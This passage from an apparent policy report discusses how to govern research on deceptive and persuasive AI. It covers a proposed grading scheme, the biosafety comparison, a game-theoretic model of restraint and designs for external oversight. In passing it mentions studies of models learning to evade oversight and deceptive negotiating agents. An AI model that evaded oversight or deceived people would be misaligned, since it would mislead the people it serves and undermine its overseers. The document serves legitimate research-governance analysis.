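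But strict grading can hinder safety research. Another of the eight studies, on how models learn to evade oversight, scored 3, 3, 4, 3 and 3. That single 4 would add background checks, government notice and compulsory redaction to a project meant to warn developers about a danger. A large company could probably afford these requirements, but a small university group might choose another subject. Redaction would also make it harder for other scientists to check the result.

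The requirement to build defences is another problem. At level 4, an auditor must confirm that the methods of detecting and countering the deception meet a minimum standard of effectiveness, but the proposal doesn't set one. Starace and colleagues admit that their mandate requires researchers to solve a problem "the field does not yet know how to solve". Taken literally, the rule could stop a team from publishing a finding that no known defence works, which other developers urgently need to know. An exception for reporting failed defences without the details of the attack would fix this.

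The scores also leave out how likely misuse is and how much the research adds to what people can already do. In the earlier calculation about the fundraising chatbot, the decision to publish depended mostly on how much fraud would have happened anyway. Under the DRL scheme, a study that documents what a commercial chatbot can already do could get the same level as one that creates a new ability. Ignoring probability is defensible when nobody can estimate it, but a reviewer can at least compare a new system with those already on the market.

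### How far the biosafety comparison holds

Biosafety levels run from 1, for germs not known to make healthy adults ill, to 4, for those that pose a high risk of life-threatening disease with no available treatment. Starace and colleagues admire the system because a pathogen gets the same level whether a scientist wants to make a vaccine or a weapon.

Biologists have been moving away from such a simple rule. When WHO (2021) announced a new edition of its laboratory manual, it rejected the usual practice of matching a pathogen's risk group to a biosafety level and wanted laboratories to consider the procedure as well as the pathogen. With COVID-19, for instance, people could do rapid tests outside a laboratory, while isolating the virus called for stricter controls. According to Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona's *The 4th edition of the WHO Laboratory Biosafety Manual has been published*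 (2021), the manual discarded the concept of biosafety levels altogether. American laboratories still use the levels, but the foreword to CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition* describes its core principle as assessing the risk of each protocol.

This suggests grading what researchers do with a deceptive model as well as the model itself, which is consistent with the idea that good intentions shouldn't lower a grade. The car negotiator poses little danger while it bargains with another program on an isolated computer. It poses more if it bargains with real customers, and more still if the team publishes it. A project could move up a level at each of these steps instead of needing the strictest precautions from the start.

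The larger difference is that an airlock can contain a virus but not a model's weights or a published method. The DRL scheme deals with this by restricting publication, which is closer to the American rules on dual-use research than to biosafety. Those rules now include a ban on federal funding for some experiments. The DRL scheme has no forbidden category. A level 4 team must tell the government about its work, but the proposal doesn't give the government the power to stop it.

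The DRL scheme is voluntary. Much biosafety advice once was too, and the CDC manual is still "not intended to be a regulatory document". Biosafety gets much of its force from funding conditions. Under the current rules for genetic engineering, institutions must register a biosafety committee, report serious accidents within 30 days and get NIH's approval before lowering a project's containment level (NIH, 2026). NIH has proposed letting committees make more of these decisions, while requiring institutions to post all their incident reports online.

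A funder could impose similar conditions on deception research. Requiring permission to lower a grade would stop a team from downgrading its own project when the precautions became inconvenient. Public incident reports would also provide evidence, which the DRL scheme lacks, about how often deceptive models leak or behave in ways their makers didn't expect.

### Alternatives and adoption

Other researchers have suggested ways to sort risky projects. Grinbaum and Adomaitis want to apply the life sciences' category of dual-use research of concern to language models, which would cover some persuasive systems that the DRL scheme might leave out. Hähnel proposes classifying dual-use risks in general along three dimensions. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, a narrower draft by Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, concerns machines that mislead users into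 seeing them as humanlike. It aims to make designers think about how much of this deception is necessary and acceptable. The draft would be relevant to Cicero's invented girlfriend, but not to its hidden attacks.

Compared with these, the DRL scheme has the advantage of telling researchers which precautions to take. It is also meant to be used before anyone builds the system. Brenneis (2025), in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, similarly argues for early measures because AI is hard to govern.

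As of early December 2026, no university, funder or conference appears to have adopted the scheme, and no other researchers appear to have published a detailed reply. Starace and colleagues suggest that ethics boards could ask for a grade when they review a project, conferences could ask authors to grade their own work, and funders could require extra review from level 3 upwards. Self-grading would be the easiest to introduce but also the easiest to abuse, since an author who chose level 2 would avoid having to build a detector. A funder could have someone else check the grade before paying for the work. Stanford's ethics panel already reviews some proposals at that stage, so it could try the scheme without a new law.

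## The arguments for and against external oversight

Even at the highest level of the DRL scheme, a research team must notify the government but doesn't need its permission. External oversight would let someone outside the team block its research. Supporters argue that researchers have the wrong incentives even when they mean well. Opponents doubt that outsiders would use that power wisely, or that it would stop much.

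### Who gains and who pays

Researchers who publish a way to make a chatbot more persuasive get citations and perhaps a better job. If a fake charity then uses the method, other people lose money. This can distort the decisions even of researchers who aren't callous, because they benefit personally and don't know the victims.

*Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025), a review of papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, gives some evidence of the problem with self-policing. It found that 57% of the papers acknowledged dual use, but 15% reported a concrete countermeasure and 7% documented a decision based on weighing harms against benefits. Most of these researchers knew about the danger, so a reminder would have achieved little. Some may have taken precautions they didn't write down, or published an attack so that defenders could repair their software. The second justification applies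 less to persuasion research.

Journals also gain from striking results. In Rappert and Selgelid's collection, the bioethicist David Resnik describes a 2011 survey in which only 7.7% of 155 biomedical journals had a written policy on dual-use research. Most editors said they hadn't reviewed any such research in the previous five years, so the survey is better evidence that journals were poorly prepared than that they made bad decisions.

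Castellacci and colleagues, writing about scientists' own use of AI, argue that voluntary norms work when people can see who is breaking them and when those who comply benefit quickly. Restraint in persuasion research meets neither condition well. A team that abandons a dangerous method gets no credit because nobody hears about it.

### Restraint and rivals

Competition makes this worse. Seumas Miller, in the same collection as Resnik, describes a firm that ought to reject an experiment because it could do more harm than good, but runs it anyway, expecting a less scrupulous rival to do the same. The firm's scientists may object, but their managers decide. University researchers compete for status and grants, which can similarly distort their judgement.

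Miller sees the same problem among governments. Each wants its own companies and universities to stay ahead, so he doubts that governments will regulate them strictly enough. Open publication is a further difficulty, because scientists in a secretive state can read everyone else's papers without publishing their own.

Miller argues that scientists produce knowledge jointly and are jointly responsible for preventing its misuse. One team can't meet that responsibility just by stopping its own research, so he suggests considering rules that bind everyone, such as compulsory licences for certain techniques. He also thinks it naive to trust scientists entirely to regulate themselves, since thousands have worked on weapons of mass destruction. That history also poses a problem for supporters of oversight, because many of those scientists were working for governments.

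### A small model of restraint

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, turn the argument about rivals into a small mathematical model. They are concerned with military uses of AI, but the reasoning also fits companies that sell persuasive chatbots. Each group chooses a level of restraint *r*, from 0 for none to 1 for complete restraint. Its rivals' average restraint is *r̄*. The group's payoff is:

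β(1 − *r*)*r̄* + γ*r* − κ*r*²

The first term is the business a group wins by being less restrained while its rivals hold back. The second is the reputation it earns for behaving well. The third is the cost of restraint, which rises faster as restraint increases. Sahoo and colleagues set β at 0.8, γ at 0.3 and κ at 0.6.

A group can't control its rivals, so it chooses the *r* that gives it the highest payoff for a given *r̄*:

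1. At the best *r*, a little more restraint neither helps nor hurts, so the slope of the payoff is zero: −β*r̄* + γ − 2κ*r* = 0.
2. Rearranging gives *r* = (γ − β*r̄*) / 2κ.
3. All the groups face the same choice, so in equilibrium they choose the same level, and *r̄* = *r*.
4. Substituting *r* for *r̄* gives *r* = γ / (2κ + β) = 0.3 / (1.2 + 0.8) = 0.15.

The groups themselves would be better off with more restraint than this. If they could all commit to one level, the best would be about 0.39, which would give each a payoff of 0.22 instead of 0.13. But if the others kept to 0.39, a group that dropped its own restraint to zero would get 0.31. The only common level at which no group gains by changing its own restraint alone is 0.15.

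These numbers are default settings in the researchers' code, not measurements, so the model illustrates the argument but does not prove it. Sahoo and colleagues assume that groups under a veto show whatever restraint the veto enforces, so the model's conclusion about vetoes is not a result. The payoff also leaves out harm to the public, so even 0.39 is only the level that suits the groups.

With these numbers, rivalry explains less than the argument implies. Setting β to zero, which removes rivalry, would raise restraint only to 0.25. Doubling the reward for good behaviour would raise it to 0.30, and conferences or customers could offer that reward without any power to forbid research.

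The formula also implies, oddly, that a group restrains itself most when its rivals show no restraint, and relaxes as they become more careful. AI companies such as Anthropic tend to describe the opposite, offering more caution if their competitors are careful too. Someone has to enforce the rules if companies mainly want to exploit each other's caution, but letting them check on one another may be enough if each is mainly afraid of being the only careful one.

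### Many hands and absent victims

Sahoo and colleagues fear that when researchers, institutions, funders and governments share responsibility, as Williams-Jones recommends, nobody has both the authority and the duty to act. In their model, each of six organisations holds a sixth of the responsibility, and each one after the first adds a 5% chance that coordination fails. The enforceable share is then 0.95⁵ / 6, or about 13%. That number is as much an assumption as the others, but the confusion over who was responsible for the Reddit experiment shows the problem is real.

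They also argue that documenting a risk can make an organisation's staff feel they have dealt with it, even if the project goes ahead unchanged.

The people who would suffer from misuse usually have no say. Sahoo and colleagues want communities exposed to military and surveillance systems to vote on equal terms with experts. Fraud victims are harder to represent because nobody knows in advance who they will be, so a consumer organisation or a bank's fraud department might have to speak for them. The members of r/ChangeMyView already had moderators who could do this.

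### What outsiders know and how long they take

Opponents of oversight point out that a committee usually knows less about a project than the people doing it. According to *Agent regret and the moral responsibility for the misuse of research results* (2025), the researchers' own assessment is the best evidence about misuse that most committees can get. Reviewers who have never trained a language model might worry about a harmless experiment and miss a dangerous one.

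But researchers also lack some of the relevant knowledge. Resnik notes that scientists may not have access to the security information needed to judge a threat. Few language researchers know how a gang moves stolen money, but a bank's investigators do. As one remedy, *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* proposes training committee members in dual-use problems and giving them a national panel to consult on difficult cases. The objection is therefore a good reason to choose reviewers carefully, but it does little to justify having no reviewers.

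Review also takes time. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says that broad limits on what AI can do in science could hold back medicine and defensive research. Similarly, someone building a detector for manipulative chatbots could wait months for permission, while fraudsters carry on without it.

In response to the general complaint that oversight causes delay, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* that good rules can make an invention usable at scale. Their examples include driver licensing and drug regulation. People do take medicines more readily when someone has tested them, but that is evidence about products, and public trust doesn't help a team that is still waiting to start its research.

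A more practical answer is to review low-risk projects quickly and spend the time saved on dangerous ones. Sahoo and colleagues expect a review to take 30 to 60 days, but some American biologists have reason to doubt such estimates because their projects have been on hold since 2025.

Vague categories cause trouble even when review is quick, because researchers may avoid any work that could fall under them. *Virologist Opinions*, an interview study, includes a warning that badly designed rules could limit the benefits of AI without making biology much safer. But clear rules can be welcome. Castellacci and colleagues cite a survey of 6,215 researchers in which 85% wanted regulatory guidance on using AI and 70% called legal uncertainty the main barrier to adopting it.

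Specific questions can make a category clearer. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* describes the Quickscan, a Dutch government tool with fifteen yes-or-no questions about a biological agent, the knowledge involved and the possible consequences of misuse. A version for persuasion could ask whether a project rewards a model for changing people's minds, and whether anyone outside the team will receive the model's weights. Two reviewers would probably answer these questions the same way, though they could still disagree about how much risk to accept.

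### Capture and work that moves abroad

An overseer may end up serving the organisations it oversees, or a government may use it against critics. Governments would be tempted to target persuasion research, because a study of how their own propaganda works could embarrass them. Sahoo and colleagues admit that governments have used national security as a pretext for suppressing research. Their safeguards include narrow grounds for refusal, published reasons, a right of appeal and a yearly review of every veto.

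Experience with ethics boards suggests that such protections help but can fail. Sahoo and colleagues credit American boards with making abuses rare, such as the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated for 40 years. They acknowledge, however, that an institution's culture can undermine a board despite its legal protection. They also reply that imperfect oversight is better than none. This is less convincing where a law already covers the worst uses, as the EU's ban on harmful manipulation does, because a new body would add less protection for the same risk of abuse.

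Strict rules in one country might also send the work to another, though that country may have rules of its own. According to *China's regulatory regime for medical biotechnology*, China set up a national ethics committee in 2020, with a subcommittee for AI, and has since made it a crime to implant gene-edited embryos illegally. These measures don't show how strictly the committee would treat persuasion research.

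Sahoo and colleagues offer nuclear weapons as evidence that international controls can work. Since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, the number of nuclear states has grown from five to nine, whereas some models predicted 20 to 30 or more by the 1980s. Those predictions may have been wrong, and alliances gave some countries less reason to build a bomb. Inspectors can also find a uranium-enrichment plant more easily than a laptop running a persuasive model.

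In *Dual use concerns in artificial intelligence and the neurosciences*, Krauel and Frewer (2024) want governments to consider a new intergovernmental agency that would monitor research in every field. Until one exists, national rules are likely to work best when they control access to a market. A company that moves its laboratory abroad, for example, still has to obey European law to sell in Europe.

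### Skills that nobody trained for

The strongest objection to external oversight of persuasion research is that general models learn to persuade anyway, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with fundraising. A committee that refused every persuasion experiment would not have prevented this, and fewer people would have known about it.

Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, deal with a similar problem by treating specialised models differently from general ones. They want some biological AI models reviewed before anyone builds them, because the developers of such models usually have a particular ability in mind. Researchers designed EVEScape, for example, to predict which mutations help a virus escape the immune system, and a reviewer could recognise the risk from a proposal like that. General-purpose models can acquire dangerous abilities that nobody intended,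 so their developers rely mainly on tests and safeguards.

This distinction also applies to persuasion. A reviewer could ask about AISI's reward model, or a deceptive car negotiator, before a team trained it. An overseer can require a company to measure how persuasive its general chatbot has become and to take precautions, but has no separate persuasion project to refuse.

Kaffee and colleagues describe a different response: forbidding misuse instead of whole lines of research. This would allow useful research to continue. But fraud is already illegal, and the people who commit it are hard to catch.

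### Six designs compared

An overseer can act at different stages and with different penalties. The table compares six designs.

| Design | Who decides | When | Sanction | Could it reach companies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder conditions | The funder, often with expert advice | Before work begins | Loss of the grant | Only those that take the money |
| Licence | A government regulator | Before work, sale or export | Fines, or loss of the licence | Yes |
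| Registry | Nobody approves the project, but researchers must record it | Before work begins | Rejection by journals, or fines if a law requires registration | Yes, with a law |
| Third-party audit | An independent auditor reports to the company or a regulator | During development and use | A bad report, or a penalty if a law attaches one | Yes |
| Controlled data access | Whoever holds the data | Before training | No access | Only those that lack their own data |
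| Institutional veto | A committee at the university or other institution | Before transfer or deployment | A cancelled contract or lost funding | Mainly those that license university research |

The early measures that Brenneis recommended in 2025 would favour oversight by funders. Hanke and colleagues also recommend acting at the funding stage, since academics build most biological AI models. They cite an analysis of more than 1,100 such models in which fewer than 1.5% had any safeguards against misuse. A funder would compare a project's risks with its benefits and recommend proportionate precautions, and most projects wouldn't need a review. In companies, an internal ethics board would do this job, at first voluntarily, which would still be self-regulation.

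Controlling data is another early measure. Hanke and colleagues cite a proposal for five levels of biological data, each with stricter access than the last. There is some evidence that this could work, because models trained without viral sequences do worse on tasks involving viruses. The closest equivalent in persuasion would be limiting access to labelled conversations like those AISI withholds, but fundraising firms and fraud gangs can use their own records instead.

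Licences reach companies more directly. Under existing export controls, for example, a company that wants to send listed technology abroad must tell the government who will receive it and what for, and deliberate violations can lead to 20 years in prison. Sahoo and colleagues credit these controls with delaying China's development of advanced semiconductors. A licence for persuasion research would be harder to define. If it covered every attempt to train software on what persuades people, it would include ordinary advertising firms. Limiting it to large projects would miss a small model that runs on a laptop.

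A registry is less demanding, since researchers only have to record what they plan to do. Castellacci and colleagues describe how scientists first resisted registering clinical trials because it seemed to imply distrust. Over about a decade, registration became a mark of good work, largely because leading journals required it. A registry of persuasion experiments would let an auditor see which tests a company had run but never published. The details would have to stay confidential, or fraudsters could use the registry to find techniques.

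Auditors need access to information the public can't see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a company's safety and security claims, based on such information. Developers can currently substantially influence when these assessments happen, what they cover and what is published about them. Auditors also need a standard to apply, and Illinois's audit law doesn't set one for persuasion.

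Only a law could make a licence, a registry or an audit compulsory for a company that pays for its own research. The other three designs work only when the company wants something from someone else, such as a grant, a dataset or a university's invention.

### A veto over transfer and deployment

Sahoo and colleagues favour the institutional veto, which would leave researchers free to investigate and publish but let a committee block the transfer or use of the results. They argue that universities, funders and online repositories could introduce this without a new treaty, and cite Brenneis in support of building it into existing institutions.

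Suppose the university team with the deceptive car negotiator wants to license it to a chain of dealers. Combining the procedures that Sahoo and colleagues propose, the university would do the following:

1. The office that handles licences writes a memo on the risks within 10 days.
2. A committee of three researchers, two ethics or policy experts, two community representatives and a lawyer considers it. Five of the eight must vote for a veto.
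3. The committee has 30 days. If it reaches no decision, the deal can go ahead.
4. If the committee allows the deal, the contract limits how the dealers may use the negotiator, requires yearly reports and lets the university inspect their records.
5. If the dealers break the terms, the university can end the licence and claim damages. If the committee blocks the deal, the team can appeal.

Unlike a conference checklist, the committee would have real power over a named customer. But the proposed grounds for a veto cover autonomous weapons, surveillance and violations of international law, so the university would have to add fraud. The voting rule also gives affected people less influence than Sahoo and colleagues want, because the two community representatives would need three more votes to block anything.

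The larger weakness is that the team could publish the method while the committee was still considering the licence. Sahoo and colleagues exclude publication from the veto in principle, but elsewhere suggest that a committee might review papers before they appear. They also want repositories to restrict who can download a model, although they accept that someone who has a copy can pass it on.

A university committee is only partly external, because the university earns money from licences. The appeals board, which would include outside experts, could correct a refusal but not a deal that the committee had wrongly allowed. A company could set up a similar committee for its own models, but managers could overrule or dissolve it unless a law protected it.
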